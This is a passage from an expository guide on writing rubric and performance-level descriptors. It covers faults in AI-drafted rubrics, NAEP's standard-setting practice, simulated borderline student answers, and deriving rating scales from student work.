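The rewritten row is better than that because a rater has to decide whether something is evidence for the reason next to it before she counts it. Four irrelevant quotations support no reason, so they earn a 1. Raters still make judgements, but smaller ones, and they may disagree about some of them, such as whether one brother who falls asleep in first period is evidence for a later start. I expect closer agreement than with "strongly supports", but only a trial with two raters could show it.

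The objection is right about the strength of the evidence. Suppose one student backs each of her three reasons with an anecdote about her family and explains how each anecdote supports its reason. Another backs two reasons with good national data, explains both links and leaves the third reason unsupported. The first essay gets a 4 and the second gets a 2, though many teachers would prefer the second. If the department counts choosing strong evidence as part of written argument, the row underrepresents the construct.

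Adding "strong" to level 4 would bring back the original problem. Sample essays would probably convey strength better, and the section on deriving descriptors from student work covers how to choose them. The rewritten row suits a class where many students still make claims without support. In a more advanced class, nearly everyone would get a 3 or a 4.

### Faults in AI-drafted rows

A few published drafts show these faults in AI-written rubrics. The oldest, which the University of North Florida published in October 2023, is a rubric that ChatGPT, using GPT-4, wrote for a lesson-planning assignment. Newer models may well write better drafts, but the faults are easy to recognise, and a teacher can look for them in any draft.

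Hedges are the oddest wording problem. Four of the five middle cells in the ChatGPT rubric contain the word "may". A student's use of resources "may be superficial or lack depth", and a plan "may not be fully tailored" to the classroom. A cell for reflections that may lack depth fits both those that do and those that don't. People write this way too, as in the science-journal row's "may be some spelling or grammar errors". The fix is to delete "may" and then check whether the sentence says what the teacher meant.

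In the same rubric, some requirements appear only at the top level. ChatGPT had first produced one description per criterion, worth 4 points, and the university then asked for descriptions at 4, 2 and 0 points. In the new version, full marks required students to use the resources "effectively and creatively" rather than just effectively, and their use of technology had to be "thoughtful and innovative" rather than "thoughtful and effective". The assignment told students to reflect on examples, plan a lesson and discuss the challenges and benefits of blended learning, but it didn't mention creativity or innovation. The model may have added these requirements to separate the top level from the middle, but an instructor who asked only for more levels could easily miss that a 4 had become harder to get.

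Joining criteria with "and" at the top level and "or" at the bottom can also make one piece of work fit two levels. A lesson plan earns 4 points if it is comprehensive, clear and feasible, among other things, and 0 points if it is unclear, incomplete or not feasible. The 2-point description begins with a clear plan and doesn't mention feasibility. A clear, complete plan that no teacher could carry out therefore fits both the 2-point and 0-point levels.

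MagicSchool's brick-wall rubric, which Riahi and colleagues printed from a 2025 workshop, has more concrete wording and a similar fault. Its first row is about a block of code that draws a brick:

| Level | Colour, line ends and size | Half bricks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct | Handled appropriately |
| 3 | Minor inaccuracies | – |
| 2 | Noticeable errors | Missing or incorrect |
| 1 | Block incomplete or missing, or not recognisable as a brick | – |

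A program that draws perfect whole bricks and no half bricks can't get a 4. The missing half bricks point to a 2, but the drawing has no noticeable errors, and level 3 doesn't mention half bricks. "Minor" and "noticeable" also overlap, since a teacher has to notice an inaccuracy before she can call it minor.

Much of the trouble comes from putting several attributes in one cell. The top cell names colour, line ends, dimensions and half bricks. Even if each is simply right or wrong, they can combine in 16 ways, too many for four descriptors to describe separately. Tierney and Simon allow more than one attribute in a criterion as long as each appears at every level. That keeps the wording consistent, but it works well only when the attributes improve or worsen together. For the brick, a teacher who thinks the four features matter equally could cover every combination by counting how many are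 correct.

The row on mortar doesn't describe the same attribute at every level. Spacing is "precise and adjustable" at level 4, "mostly consistent" at 3 and "irregular or fixed" at 2. A student whose spacing is perfectly regular but can't be adjusted fits both 3 and 2. She may also lose points in the next row, which again requires adjustable mortar. That row is the easiest to repair because it is about how many settings a user can change. The teacher could list the settings and state how many each level requires.

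At level 1, all six MagicSchool rows describe what is missing or wrong. Tierney and Simon object to purely negative descriptions at the low levels because such wording may discourage students, though they accept words such as "none" at the end of a continuous scale. The Council of Europe wants descriptors to say what a learner can do. Level 1 in the evidence row could read "The essay gives reasons without evidence", which credits the student with the reasons. The note about missing reasons would then matter even more.

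Bare qualifiers appear in drafts from several tools. In *Rubrics & AI*, Morales (2025) describes asking Copilot, ChatGPT, MagicSchool and Brisk for a rubric for a grade 6 and 7 spoken-word project when he was a student teacher at the University of British Columbia. The drafts marked progress with words such as "minimal", "some", "appropriate" and "vivid". Morales asked what would separate an appropriate showing of knowledge from a vivid one. The words don't form a single scale. "Minimal" and "some" describe amount, "appropriate" describes fit and "vivid" describes style, so a poem with a single startling image would be both minimal and vivid.

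There are too few drafts here to show how common each fault is, and neither the workshop nor the student teacher's comparison tested whether raters using the drafts agreed with each other.

### Why polished wording can hide a missing boundary

Suppose a teacher notices the shifting attributes and asks the AI system to fix them. It returns "The evidence is slightly convincing", "moderately convincing", "mainly convincing" and "extremely convincing". The levels use parallel grammar, describe the same attribute and have an obvious order. The row passes Tierney and Simon's check for consistency, but it still doesn't define how convincing the evidence has to be for a 3.

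Four levels need three boundaries, but the words here give only the order of the levels. Two teachers could rank the same 30 essays identically and still give different scores to 17 of them. One might give a 4 to the top 5, a 3 to the next 10, a 2 to the next 10 and a 1 to the last 5, while the other gives a 4 to the top 12, a 3 to the next 10, a 2 to the next 6 and a 1 to the last 2. Both could defend their scores from the rubric. Rewriting the row more elegantly wouldn't help, and a generator that has never seen the class's essays has no information about where they fall.

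The Council of Europe describes a simple test of wording, in which people like the scale's future users put its cut-up pieces back in order and then say which phrases helped or confused them. The test can be refined by removing one level to see whether they can find the gap. The science-journal row would probably fail quickly, but the "convincing" row would pass, because anyone can put "slightly" below "extremely". Another test is to take each pair of neighbouring levels and name one change to an essay that would move it up. In the rewritten evidence row, an essay moves from 2 to 3 when its last unsupported reason gets evidence. In the "convincing" row, the only change anyone could name is making the essay more convincing.

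Automated checks can have the same blind spot. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which GPT-4.1 suggests level descriptors and scores the finished rubric against a "rubric of rubrics". This check rewards more than parallel grammar, since it gives 40% of the weight to whether the levels are distinct, and its top level for language requires observable evidence. But its own levels depend on the words "all", "most", "some" and "few". Its second-best level for language, a criterion about avoiding vague descriptors, uses a hedge and two qualifiers when it allows writing that "may include some minor, undefined subjective terms".

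In the experiment, 36 people wrote two rubrics each. Rubrics written with the full tool averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 and 78.4 for two groups that had simpler feedback. GPT-4.1 assigned these scores, and the full tool could rewrite a rubric to raise its score on the same scale. Two English tutors checked the model's scores for essays, but nobody checked its scores for rubrics or tried out the rubrics with several raters. The higher scores may reflect clearer boundaries between levels, or wording that GPT-4.1 tends to score highly.

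A much smaller trial by Bai and colleagues is more informative about wording. Six volunteers wrote a rubric and immediately had the model use it to score a piece of writing. One realised that their criterion for organisation also measured grammar, and decided to narrow it to structure. Another found that using the rubric straight away exposed its flaws. Six people is a small sample, but faults like these are hard to see until there is work to score.

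The assessment scholar Sadler argues that words can't represent standards of quality and that students have to learn those standards by judging real work, as Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) recount in *Using rubrics for formative purposes*. Jonsson and colleagues reply that critics of rubrics have mostly offered anecdotes and personal experience. I think Sadler is about half right when it comes to the evidence row, because words can distinguish a reason with evidence from one without it but do a poor job of conveying how strong the evidence should be.

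### When students benefit from a rubric

Better wording helps students only if they use the rubric while they can still improve their work. An earlier meta-analysis by Panadero and colleagues found that rubrics raised students' performance by about 0.45 standard deviations compared with control groups, but the results varied widely. To find out why, Jonsson and colleagues took the 40 effect sizes from the 15 best-designed studies and compared those above the median of 0.411 with those below it.

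In all seven studies whose effects were entirely above the median, someone explained to students how to use the rubric to improve their work, or trained them to do so. In six, someone also explained what the criteria meant. Students usually wrote or made something, got feedback or assessed it themselves, and then revised it. In one of the weaker studies, the researchers only posted the rubric in an online forum.

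But three of the six studies with uniformly weak results also included the explanation, the training, the feedback and the chance to revise. Jonsson and colleagues attribute much of this to the rubrics. In a study by Bohlin, fourth-graders answered questions such as whether sugar dissolves faster as cubes or as loose crystals. The rubric covered science words, the number of details, whether all the parts were there and whether the answer made sense. This gives some support to the objection to counting, because a pupil could count her details without finding out which ones mattered. Brewer's study of science writing had a similar gap. In the third study, Montanero and colleagues themselves said that the rubric's format was hard for primary pupils to interpret.

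Accessible language isn't a complete explanation either. Goodrich Andrade gave middle-school students rubrics for three essays. The first rubric, which was not very student-friendly, had no effect. The later two were in plainer language, but only the second essay improved, perhaps because the third was a harder kind of essay. Jonsson and colleagues advise treating all their findings as hypotheses, because they had to rely on what the published articles reported and unsuccessful studies may never have been published. Their comparison also can't separate the effect of a rubric's wording from the effects of everything else the teachers did.

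One of the successful studies, by Andrade and colleagues, suggests a practical test of wording. Elementary-school pupils used a coloured pencil to underline a key phrase in the rubric, such as "clearly states an opinion", then underlined the place in their own draft that met it. If they couldn't find one, they wrote themselves a reminder for the final version. A pupil using the rewritten evidence row could underline each reason, its evidence and the sentence that connects them, but it's hard to say what she should underline for "mainly convincing".

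## How testing programmes write performance-level descriptors

Testing programmes have the same trouble with "proficient" that a pupil has with "mainly convincing". The stakes are higher because a state may use the word to report on every eighth-grader it tests. Programmes address this with a test-wide performance-level descriptor (PLD), which some call an achievement-level descriptor (ALD).

### What the descriptors are for

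*A Guide to Understanding and Developing Performance Level Descriptors* (Perie, 2007) divides a performance standard into the name of the level, a written description (the performance-level descriptor, or PLD) and a minimum score, called the cut score. A test with four levels has three cut scores. In standard setting, a panel studies the PLDs and the test's questions, or items, and recommends the lowest score that fits each description.

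A testing programme can use performance-level descriptors (PLDs) early, to decide which items to write, and later, on score reports. In *Designing and Developing Educational Assessments*, a chapter in the fifth edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, Huff, Nichols and Schneider (2025) want PLDs to guide item writing from the start. They reprint an example from PARCC, a testing partnership, on finding the missing number in a third-grade multiplication or division problem. Students who exceed expectations can do this when both factors are above 5 and no higher than 10. Students who meet expectations can do it when one factor is at least 5. Students who are approaching expectations can do it when both factors are 5 or less, or when one is 10.

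An item writer can work directly from these descriptors. For the top level she might write 7 × ? = 56, and for the "approaching" level 4 × ? = 12. The wording avoids the usual vague qualifiers, but the levels still overlap. The item 4 × ? = 20 fits both "meets" and "approaching" because its larger factor is 5.

Conventional programmes write their PLDs after the first round of testing, as the opening step of standard setting. The panel then has to find a cut score on a test that nobody designed around the levels. Huff and colleagues describe the use of detailed PLDs in test design as "nascent at best". One objection to this use is that items written for a level often turn out easier or harder than planned. They respond that item writers should investigate each mismatch and revise either the item or their assumptions.

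They also advise the design team to define its verbs before it writes any PLDs. "Identify" might mean picking the right name for a shape from a list, while "name" means coming up with it unaided. For "interpret a graph", the team should ask, as in the coloured-pencil exercise, what it would circle or underline in an answer as evidence that the student had interpreted the graph and not just described it.

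### Perie's process

In Perie's process, policymakers first choose the number of levels, which should be the smallest that serves the test's purpose and rarely more than four. Meaningful differences between levels are hard to describe when there are more than four. A test also has limited precision, and each extra cut score uses some of it.

Testing programmes then name the levels. Perie reports Michael Beck's advice to avoid names such as "average", "needs improvement" and "approaching the standard". "Approaching" applies to everyone in the level, so it doesn't help anyone picture the student at its edge. Beck also advises against "novice" and "apprentice", two of the four names in Tierney and Simon's science-journal row. Neutral names such as "Level 3" have fewer connotations.

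The name of a performance level can mislead people for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students and reports results for the country and the states, but not for individuals. People often take "NAEP Proficient" to mean "at grade level". In *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*, written for the board that sets the levels, Davidson warns that the evidence doesn't support this reading, partly because the United States has no common definition of grade level.

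Next, policymakers write a policy definition for each level except the lowest. Each definition is one or two sentences long, answers the question "How good is good enough?" and applies to every subject and grade. The federal No Child Left Behind Act required each state to report one level as proficient, and Perie collected the states' definitions of that level. Florida's described partial success with challenging content and inconsistent performance, while Idaho's described thorough knowledge and mastery. Perie argues that such differences help explain why pass rates varied so much between states, since a panel that reads "mastery" will set a higher cut score than one that reads "satisfactory". This is plausible, but she offers it as an argument and calls for research on the link.

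Five to eight educators and content experts, together with policymakers, then write the full descriptors for each subject and grade. They work from the test specifications, which set out what the test covers, rather than from the items in any one version of the test, because the programme will replace those items. They can begin by listing the skills of the middle level, then add skills for the level above and remove some for the level below.

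The writers also have to decide how the levels will differ. In New Jersey's descriptors, advanced fourth-grade readers had an additional skill, connecting details to generate new ideas. In Puerto Rico's, advanced students did much the same things as proficient students, but "consistently" instead of "usually". Perie accepts both approaches, but the second would fail the Council of Europe's rule against levels that differ only by a swapped word.

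Perie, Hess and Gong (2008) say in *Writing Performance Level Descriptors* that a performance-level descriptor (PLD) should describe only what the test measures. For example, the descriptor for a science test shouldn't include "conducts controlled experiments" if students don't get to conduct one during the test. They also want the wording to reflect how much each topic counts toward the score. In one state, half of the points on the eighth-grade mathematics test came from algebra, but the descriptor's only clear reference to algebra was a short sentence about solving multi-step equations.

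After the panel has set the cut scores, the programme can add sample items to each description. Perie mentions one rule for choosing them: at least 65% of students at the level answer the item correctly, and that share is at least 35 percentage points higher than in the level below. An item that 70% of Proficient students and 30% of Basic students get right would qualify, but not if 50% of Basic students got it right, because a 20-point gap is too small to distinguish the levels well.

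### Four descriptors for one skill

Item writers, panels and parents need different things from a description, so Egan, Schneider and Ferrara proposed four types of PLD in 2012. *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Michaels, Egan and colleagues, 2018) sets out the four types by purpose and audience. The made-up examples below all describe the Proficient level of a test in which students read two articles about school starting times and write an argument.

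| Type | Main readers | Example for using evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Policymakers | Students show a solid command of grade 8 writing |
| Range | Item writers, teachers | Students support every reason with relevant evidence, from one article at the bottom of the level and from both at the top |
| Target | Standard-setting panel | A student who has only just reached Proficient supports every reason with relevant evidence from one article, but can't yet combine the two |
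| Reporting | Parents, the public | Students can likely support their reasons with relevant evidence from one article |

The policy descriptor doesn't mention evidence because it has to cover every skill in the subject. The range descriptor is the closest of the four to a rubric cell. The programme writes the reporting descriptor last, after it has seen the results. In this example, most Proficient students couldn't combine the articles, so the programme left that skill out. It should then revise the range descriptor to match.

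Programmes don't use these labels consistently. Huff and colleagues give NAEP's fourth-grade mathematics descriptions, which cover fractions, rulers and calculators, as an example of policy definitions. NAEP's board treats them as content descriptions, a more detailed type that it derives from the policy definitions.

### The student just over the boundary

Suppose students who score from 60 to 79 on a test have the skills the state means by "Proficient", and the typical one scores 70. If the panel pictures this typical student and asks what she would score, it will recommend a cut score of 70. Students who score from 60 to 69 are then classified as Basic, even though they have the skills. The panel cannot tell from a description of the typical student, even an accurate one, how much weaker a student can be and still belong in the level.

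The target descriptor describes what a student who has only just reached a level can do. In the bookmark method, a common form of standard setting, the programme arranges the items from easiest to hardest. Each panellist goes through them and marks the point where a student who is only just Proficient would no longer have a good chance of success, often defined as two in three. A panellist who pictures a typical Proficient student will place the mark too far along.

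Perie cites an experiment by Impara, Giraud and Plake (2000), who found that panellists recommended a wider range of cut scores when nobody had clearly defined the borderline student. This is good evidence that a clear definition brings panellists' scores closer together, but it doesn't show that the scores are right, since a panel could agree closely on a borderline student who is much too strong.

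Michaels and colleagues note that the writers of reporting descriptors also have to choose which student to describe. In their example, the Proficient level starts at 212 and its midpoint is 236. A description that holds for every Proficient student can include only the skills needed for items up to about 212, so it is almost the same as a description of the strongest Basic students. Adding skills from higher up the scale makes the description more impressive but no longer true of students near the cut. Michaels and colleagues suggest writing short descriptions of students entering the level, midway through it and near the top.

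### "Should" or "can"

Specialists disagree about whether a performance-level descriptor should state what students ought to be able to do or what they have shown they can do, and the dispute is largely about when to write it. Perie wants the descriptors written before the cut scores, because they express policy. If a programme sets the cut scores first and then summarises the items that fall in each level, whatever happened to be on one year's test ends up defining "Proficient". Lewis and Green argued in 1997 that the descriptors should come after the cut scores, so that they reflect what students actually did.

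There is a case both for descriptors that state what students should be able to do and for descriptors that state what they can do. According to Michaels and colleagues, Mercado and Egan (2005) found that descriptors written before standard setting didn't match those based on the final cut scores. Mercado and Egan recommended using "should" statements to set the standard and then adjusting them to what students can do. Adjusting the statements can erase the original expectation, and with it any sign that students fell short of it. Programmes can avoid this by keeping both versions.

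NAEP now keeps both, after a long argument over its "should" statements. *Mapping Test Items to the 1992 NAEP Mathematics Achievement Level Descriptions* (Sugrue, Novak and colleagues, 1995) concluded that the descriptions of Basic, Proficient and Advanced didn't match what students could do. The mathematics educators who compared the items with the descriptions also disagreed with one another. Results for reading were better. Davidson recounts a 1995 study in which two panels sorted the items by different methods and largely agreed, which the researchers took as support for the reading descriptions.

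### How NAEP checks what students can do

The National Assessment Governing Board's *Math and Reading Reporting ALDs for Board Action* (2022) contains NAEP's "can" statements, which describe what students at each level "can likely" do. Mathematics and reading experts wrote them in week-long workshops, using items from the 2019 tests. According to Davidson, an item belonged to a level if students in that level had about a 67% chance of answering it correctly. The experts then described the skills that the items in each level required. They had to base every statement on at least two items, because a single item can be hard for reasons peculiar to it.

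The same experts then rated how well the new statements matched the older "should" descriptions. The ratings were moderate or strong except for the Advanced level in twelfth-grade mathematics. This evidence is useful but not fully independent, because the experts were judging statements they had just written. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for NAEP Civics, US History and Science* (2023) describes a second round that used the same method.

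The meaning of "can" depends on the 67% rule, which is a convention. Some earlier NAEP studies used 50%. If 60% of Proficient students answer an item correctly, it counts as something they can do under the 50% rule but not under the 67% rule. "Can likely" applies to each statement separately. The Basic level for fourth-grade reading has seven statements about literary texts. If a student had exactly a 67% chance of showing each skill, and the skills were unrelated, the chance of showing all seven would be 0.67⁷, or about 6%. Reading skills are related, so the real figure would be higher, but it would still be wrong to treat the list as a profile of each Basic student.

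Descriptors based on data can still be vague. At the Proficient level, eighth-graders reading literature can likely give "some explanation" of how their evidence supports their ideas, and at the Advanced level they give "a thorough explanation". The experts had seen the items behind those phrases, but most readers haven't. The wording is vague partly for security reasons, because reviewers asked for changes where a statement might reveal an item.

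One statement for fourth-grade informational texts, about restating a problem or solution from a single section, appears word for word at both Basic and Proficient. Students at both levels may well have this skill, but the statement can't help distinguish between them. The 22 outside reviewers, from 13 states, were responsible for checking that the statements were distinguishable across levels.

Davidson's report illustrates Proficient eighth-grade mathematics with skills such as measuring an object to the nearest half unit, but the Board's document lists those skills under fourth grade. If a specialist report on validity can assign a sensible-sounding description to the wrong grade, a teacher skimming an AI draft could easily do the same.

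The statements also go out of date. The Board planned to revise the reading and mathematics statements after the 2026 tests, which follow new frameworks.

### Simulated students for the panel

Standard-setting panels would benefit from seeing answers by students right at the boundary between performance levels, but they may have to meet before scoring is finished. *If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student* (Quesen, 2026), a study from the research organisation WestEd, tested whether language models could write such answers.

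Quesen used five published items from NAEP's 2017 eighth-grade reading test and asked two models for ten answers to each item at six levels of ability. She trained the first, a small open model called Qwen3-4B, on real student answers matched to estimates of the students' ability. The second, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no special training, but its prompt contained the scoring rubric, scored student answers and the spread of scores to expect at the requested ability. Quesen later dropped a one-point item because the model couldn't produce meaningful variation on it.

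Both models were poor at writing realistic weak answers. At ability levels where students should have shown limited skill, the trained model still cited evidence from the text in 70–100% of its answers. On the hardest item, the length of Gemini's answers barely changed with the ability requested. Length is a crude measure, but this suggests the model was not following the instruction.

One item asked students to say what kind of person a merchant in a story was and to support the answer with a detail. For a student near the Basic cut score, Gemini wrote that the merchant was honest because he remembered to pay back an innkeeper after a long time. That judgement is sound and the detail supports it, so the answer would give a panel little idea of where a borderline student struggles. The trained model's answer was better because it contained a mistake a real student might make. It described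 the merchant as greedy for asking a huge price for five eggs, apparently confusing him with the innkeeper.

Quesen concluded that neither method was ready for use and that people must review the answers. Her main worry was that a programme that used such answers to estimate difficulty would underestimate how hard its items are. Panellists could also set the cut score too high, because sample answers that are too good for a borderline student may lead them to picture a stronger one.

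Both models are well behind the best now available, but a better model may not solve the problem. Quesen cites research by Acquaye and colleagues (2026) suggesting that weaker models simulate students more convincingly because stronger ones have trouble making believable mistakes.

The study tested AI-written answers, so it doesn't show how well an AI system would write the PLDs. An experiment like the one by Impara and colleagues could test this. Some panels would set cut scores using target descriptors written by experts, and others would use AI drafts. The researchers could then compare the cut scores and how much the panellists disagreed. Asking experts whether the drafts read well would be cheaper but much less informative.

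### What a classroom teacher can borrow

Teachers can use the policy step almost unchanged. Before asking an AI tool for a rubric, the teacher decides what the levels are for. If she only wants to know which students need another lesson on evidence, two levels may be enough, even though the Canvas generator will produce as many as eight. If a 3 should mean "ready for the unit on answering objections", she can put that in the prompt and check the draft against it.

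Boundary descriptions also work in a classroom, and they take only a few minutes to write. For the rewritten evidence row, with three reasons required, the boundary between 2 and 3 looks like this:

- The weakest essay that still earns a 3 has evidence for all three reasons and doesn't explain how any of it supports them.
- The strongest essay that earns only a 2 has evidence for two reasons, explains both links well and has no evidence for the third.

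A teacher who prefers the second essay has found a fault in the row before scoring anything.

A teacher can't reproduce the rest of this process in a classroom. She can ask a colleague to argue with her about those two essays, but she can't convene a panel for every assignment. She also has no scaled items, which are items whose difficulty has been measured on the same scale as students' scores. NAEP can place students in levels by their test scores and then check which items students at each level get right. A teacher using a rubric row assigns the score from the descriptor, so if she followed it, the essays she scored 3 will match the description of a 3. Rereading them tests her consistency, not whether the descriptor is accurate about what the students can do.

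She can still check the descriptor against performance on the next essay. Suppose eight students scored 3 or better for evidence in an essay on school starting times. When the class writes about phones in school, she counts how many of the eight again support every reason. Eight students are too few for anything like NAEP's 67% rule, since each one shifts the result by 12.5 percentage points. The new topic may also be harder. But if only two of the eight do it again, she shouldn't tell parents that a 3 means "can support an argument with evidence".

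## Deriving descriptors from student work

A teacher could collect student work first and write descriptors from it, rather than check a descriptor against the next essay and find its faults only after grading with it. Researchers in Western Australia rebuilt a school writing rubric from exemplars, but most of the research on this approach comes from foreign-language testing. Language testers contrast intuitive descriptors, which experts write from experience of what each level looks like, with empirical descriptors, which come from samples of performance or data about learners.

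The main objection to intuitive descriptors is that experts can put a description at the wrong level. North (1996), in *Description and Assessment of Foreign Language Learning Proficiency*, points out that the mistake then becomes part of the scale. Training raters to use the scale consistently won't remove the mistake, because they will all apply the same misplaced description.

### Yes-or-no questions at the boundaries

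With an ordinary rubric, a rater compares a performance with several descriptions and picks the closest. *Constructing rating scales for second language tests* (Upshur and Turner, 1995) replaced the descriptions with an ordered set of yes-or-no questions, each about the boundary between two levels.

Upshur and Turner (1999), in *Systematic effects in the rating of second-language speaking ability*, describe how twelve primary-school teachers near Montreal built two scales of this kind for pupils learning English. In one task, pupils watched a short video and retold the story. In the other, they recorded an audio letter to an exchange student. The teachers recorded 36 sixth-graders and the project selected 12 performances of each task. A team of six teachers and a researcher then built the scale for each task:

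1. Each member sorts the 12 performances into a better half and a poorer half without consulting the others.
2. The team compares the results and settles any differences.
3. The team finds a feature that separates the two halves and turns it into a yes-or-no question.

The team repeats these steps on smaller groups of performances until it has a question for every boundary. A six-level scale needs five questions, but a rater answers only two or three for each pupil.

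For the story, the question that separated the halves was whether the pupil told it coherently, with all three of its elements and no long pauses. For the audio letter, it was whether the pupil used at least two sentence patterns and expanded on them. Both scales were meant to measure speaking ability, but the story scale mostly checks content and the letter scale mostly checks grammar and pronunciation. Upshur and Turner suggest the scales differ because the teachers knew the story and could check whether a pupil had told it, but couldn't know what a child had meant to put in a letter. They conclude that scales should be specific to the task. Their result also points to a risk in the method, which picks out whatever separates the performances most visibly, and that may not be what the school wanted to measure.

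The teachers then tested 255 pupils, with three teachers rating each recording, and used all six levels of both scales. Differences in ability between pupils made up 86% of the variation that the statistical model assigned to pupils, tasks and raters, while task difficulty made up 9% and the raters' severity 5%. This is a good result for teachers with little training, but no group used an ordinary scale, so we can't tell from the study whether the yes-or-no questions were responsible.

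Of the twelve raters who used the audio-letter scale, the six teachers who had built it were the harshest. If building the scale made no difference to severity, the chance of that split would be 1 in 924. Upshur and Turner suspect that raters are more lenient when they understand a scale less well. A teacher who receives a finished rubric from an AI system is in the same position as the six raters who didn't build the scale.

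### Twelve essays and three questions

The same steps work for one row of a classroom rubric. In this made-up example, a grade 8 class has written essays on whether school should start later, and the assignment asked for three reasons. The teacher picks twelve essays that cover a wide range and removes the names. She and a colleague separately sort the essays into a better six and a poorer six, judging only the use of evidence.

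The teacher and her colleague agree about ten of the essays, but she put essay D in the better half and essay G in the poorer half, and her colleague did the opposite. Essay D gives two figures from a public health agency and explains neither. Essay G tells three stories about the writer's family, including one about a brother who falls asleep in first period, and explains well how each supports a reason. After some discussion they choose D because a reader who doesn't know the family could check its evidence, though G would also have been a reasonable choice.

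Then they split each half again, which gives four piles.

| Pile | Essays | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | Outside sources for at least two reasons, and at least two of the links explained |
| 3 | D, E, F | Outside sources for at least two reasons, but at most one link explained |
| 2 | G, H, I | Only the experiences of the writer's family and friends |
| 1 | J, K, L | None; the essays repeat their reasons in other words |

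Each pair of neighbouring piles now gets a question.

| Boundary | Question |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Do at least two reasons have evidence from outside the writer's family and friends? |
| 3 and 4 | Does the essay explain how that outside evidence supports at least two reasons? |
| 1 and 2 | Does any reason have evidence of any kind? |

A rater first asks the question that separates scores of 2 and 3. If the answer is yes, she then asks the one that separates 3 and 4, and if it is no, the one that separates 1 and 2. Two answers are enough to score any essay, including one with no reasons, which gets a 1.

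Upshur and Turner have each team agree on the skill before it starts sorting, which gives the team a reason to reject a convenient question that doesn't measure that skill. For example, if the better essays are also much longer, "Is the essay over 400 words?" might separate the halves just as well, and raters would rarely disagree about the answer. The two teachers should still reject it because length isn't part of their department's definition of argument.

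Unlike the earlier rewrite of the evidence row, these questions give the essay with good national data a higher score than the one with only family anecdotes. They still don't separate good sources from bad ones, since a figure from an unreliable website counts as outside evidence.

Sample essays can help raters, and the piles of student work are a good place to find them. Essays D and G are the most useful pair because they fall on either side of a boundary that two teachers had to argue about. Raters learn less from an obvious 4 and an obvious 1. To illustrate strong evidence, the teacher should choose an essay with good sources and plain prose, so that raters don't mistake polish for strength.

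Sorting by halves puts three of the twelve essays in the top pile however good they are, so the best work in a weak class becomes the model for a 4. If level 4 is called "Exceeds standard", the teacher still has to compare pile 4 with the standard. She should also try the questions on the rest of the class's essays, because a feature that separates these twelve may not separate the other eighteen.

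### Recorded speech, analysed scripts and teachers' ratings

The language tester Glenn Fulcher worked from recordings of speech. *Glenn Fulcher's Thirty-Five Years of Contribution to Language Testing and Assessment* (Fulcher, Panahi and Mohebbi, 2022) traces the idea to a 1987 paper in which he showed that the speaking descriptors of ELTS, a British test of English, didn't match how people talked in real interactions. For his own fluency scale, he transcribed learners' speech and developed categories from the transcripts, including uncertainty about what to say and repairs to grammar or word choice. A learner who pauses to think of an idea and one who pauses to fix a verb can both sound "hesitant", but the two pauses indicate different things about their English.

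In 1993 Fulcher compared his scales for fluency and accuracy with the ELTS scale. The fluency scale formed a coherent, ordered measure with three bands. Fulcher and colleagues conclude that building scales from data improves reliability and validity, though Fulcher is not a neutral reviewer of his own work.

Knoch (2009), in *Diagnostic assessment of writing*, made a more direct comparison, using a writing test for new students at the University of Auckland. Knoch first measured features of 601 scripts and wrote detailed descriptors from the results. Ten trained raters then scored 100 scripts with both the new scale and the university's existing one, whose descriptors were less specific. With the new scale, the raters were generally more consistent, separated the students better and distinguished more clearly between aspects of writing. Most also preferred it.

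This is good evidence for the new scale, but that scale was more detailed than the other as well as being derived from data. Detail alone might have produced much of the improvement, in which case an expert or an AI system might have achieved it without looking at any scripts. A third scale, equally detailed but written from intuition, would have helped to settle this.

North worked with Günther Schneider on a Swiss project that took its wording from existing scales and used teachers' judgements of real learners to decide where each descriptor belonged. The team split published language scales into single statements and wrote some new ones, collecting about 1,000 descriptors in each of two years. In 32 workshops, teachers sorted strips of paper with descriptors on them into categories and levels. The team discarded descriptors that teachers found unclear or placed inconsistently.

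Teachers then filled in questionnaires about their own students. For each descriptor, such as being able to make a simple purchase, they rated the learner from 0 (beyond the learner's capabilities) to 4 (clearly below the learner's level). A statistical analysis ordered the descriptors by difficulty, placing those that teachers thought only the strongest learners could do above those that most could do. Teachers also rated the same video recordings, so the analysis could adjust for how strict each teacher was.

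The project involved 100 teachers in its first year and 184 in its second, and produced a ten-level scale. North analysed the second year's listening and speaking descriptors on their own, then again with 62 descriptors fixed at their first-year difficulty. The two sets of difficulty values correlated at 0.992. The values were very stable, although he had already removed eight descriptors that had shifted between the years.

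Some categories were dropped because descriptors of sociocultural competence didn't fit the scale and teachers had to guess whether their students could handle formal meetings or business letters. Many teachers also used the ratings to spread their students out, which exaggerated the range of ability in a class. North said that the final cut-offs between levels were still a matter of judgement and that the scale had not yet been shown to be valid in use.

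The Swiss project is neither purely intuitive nor purely empirical. In *Revisiting rating scale development for rater-mediated language performance assessments*, Knoch, Deygers and Khamboonruang (2021) reviewed 36 studies and argued that this division is too simple. *Developing assessment scales for large-scale speaking tests* (2011) recommends combining the two approaches. Developers can also test a scale after writing it. In *Rating scales for assessing academic speaking*, Berger (2016) had university teachers in Austria sort the descriptors of two existing scales into levels, then calibrated the descriptors statistically.

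### Can wide reading replace local samples?

If a teacher gives an AI system only an assignment and a standard, the draft is intuitive with respect to her class, because it isn't based on her students' work. But the system was trained on an enormous amount of text, including many rubrics and essays, so the draft is something like the Swiss pool of descriptors before any teacher had used it to rate a learner.

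The Swiss project shows that such a pool can be valuable. In the first year alone, 212 descriptors reached calibration, most of them presumably adapted from other people's scales. A model trained on many rubrics may well suggest a feature that two teachers would miss. It can also describe work better than any the class has produced, which would be hard to derive from twelve weak essays.

Placing the levels is harder without local student work. Turner and Upshur (2002), in *Rating Scales Derived From Student Samples*, had three teams build scales from two samples of writing by learners of English. The content of the scales varied considerably, even though the teams had similar ideas about what writing ability was. When the teams used their scales to rate compositions, the sample a scale was built from had a major effect on the ratings, while the team that built it had a minor one. This suggests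 that a shared idea of good writing isn't enough to fix the levels, though two samples can't show how large the effect of the sample usually is.

Developers still have some influence over criteria derived from student work. In *Listening to the Voices of Rating Scale Developers*, Turner (2000) followed one team of teachers and identified moments when their actions, or how they used the sample of student work, could influence the criteria.

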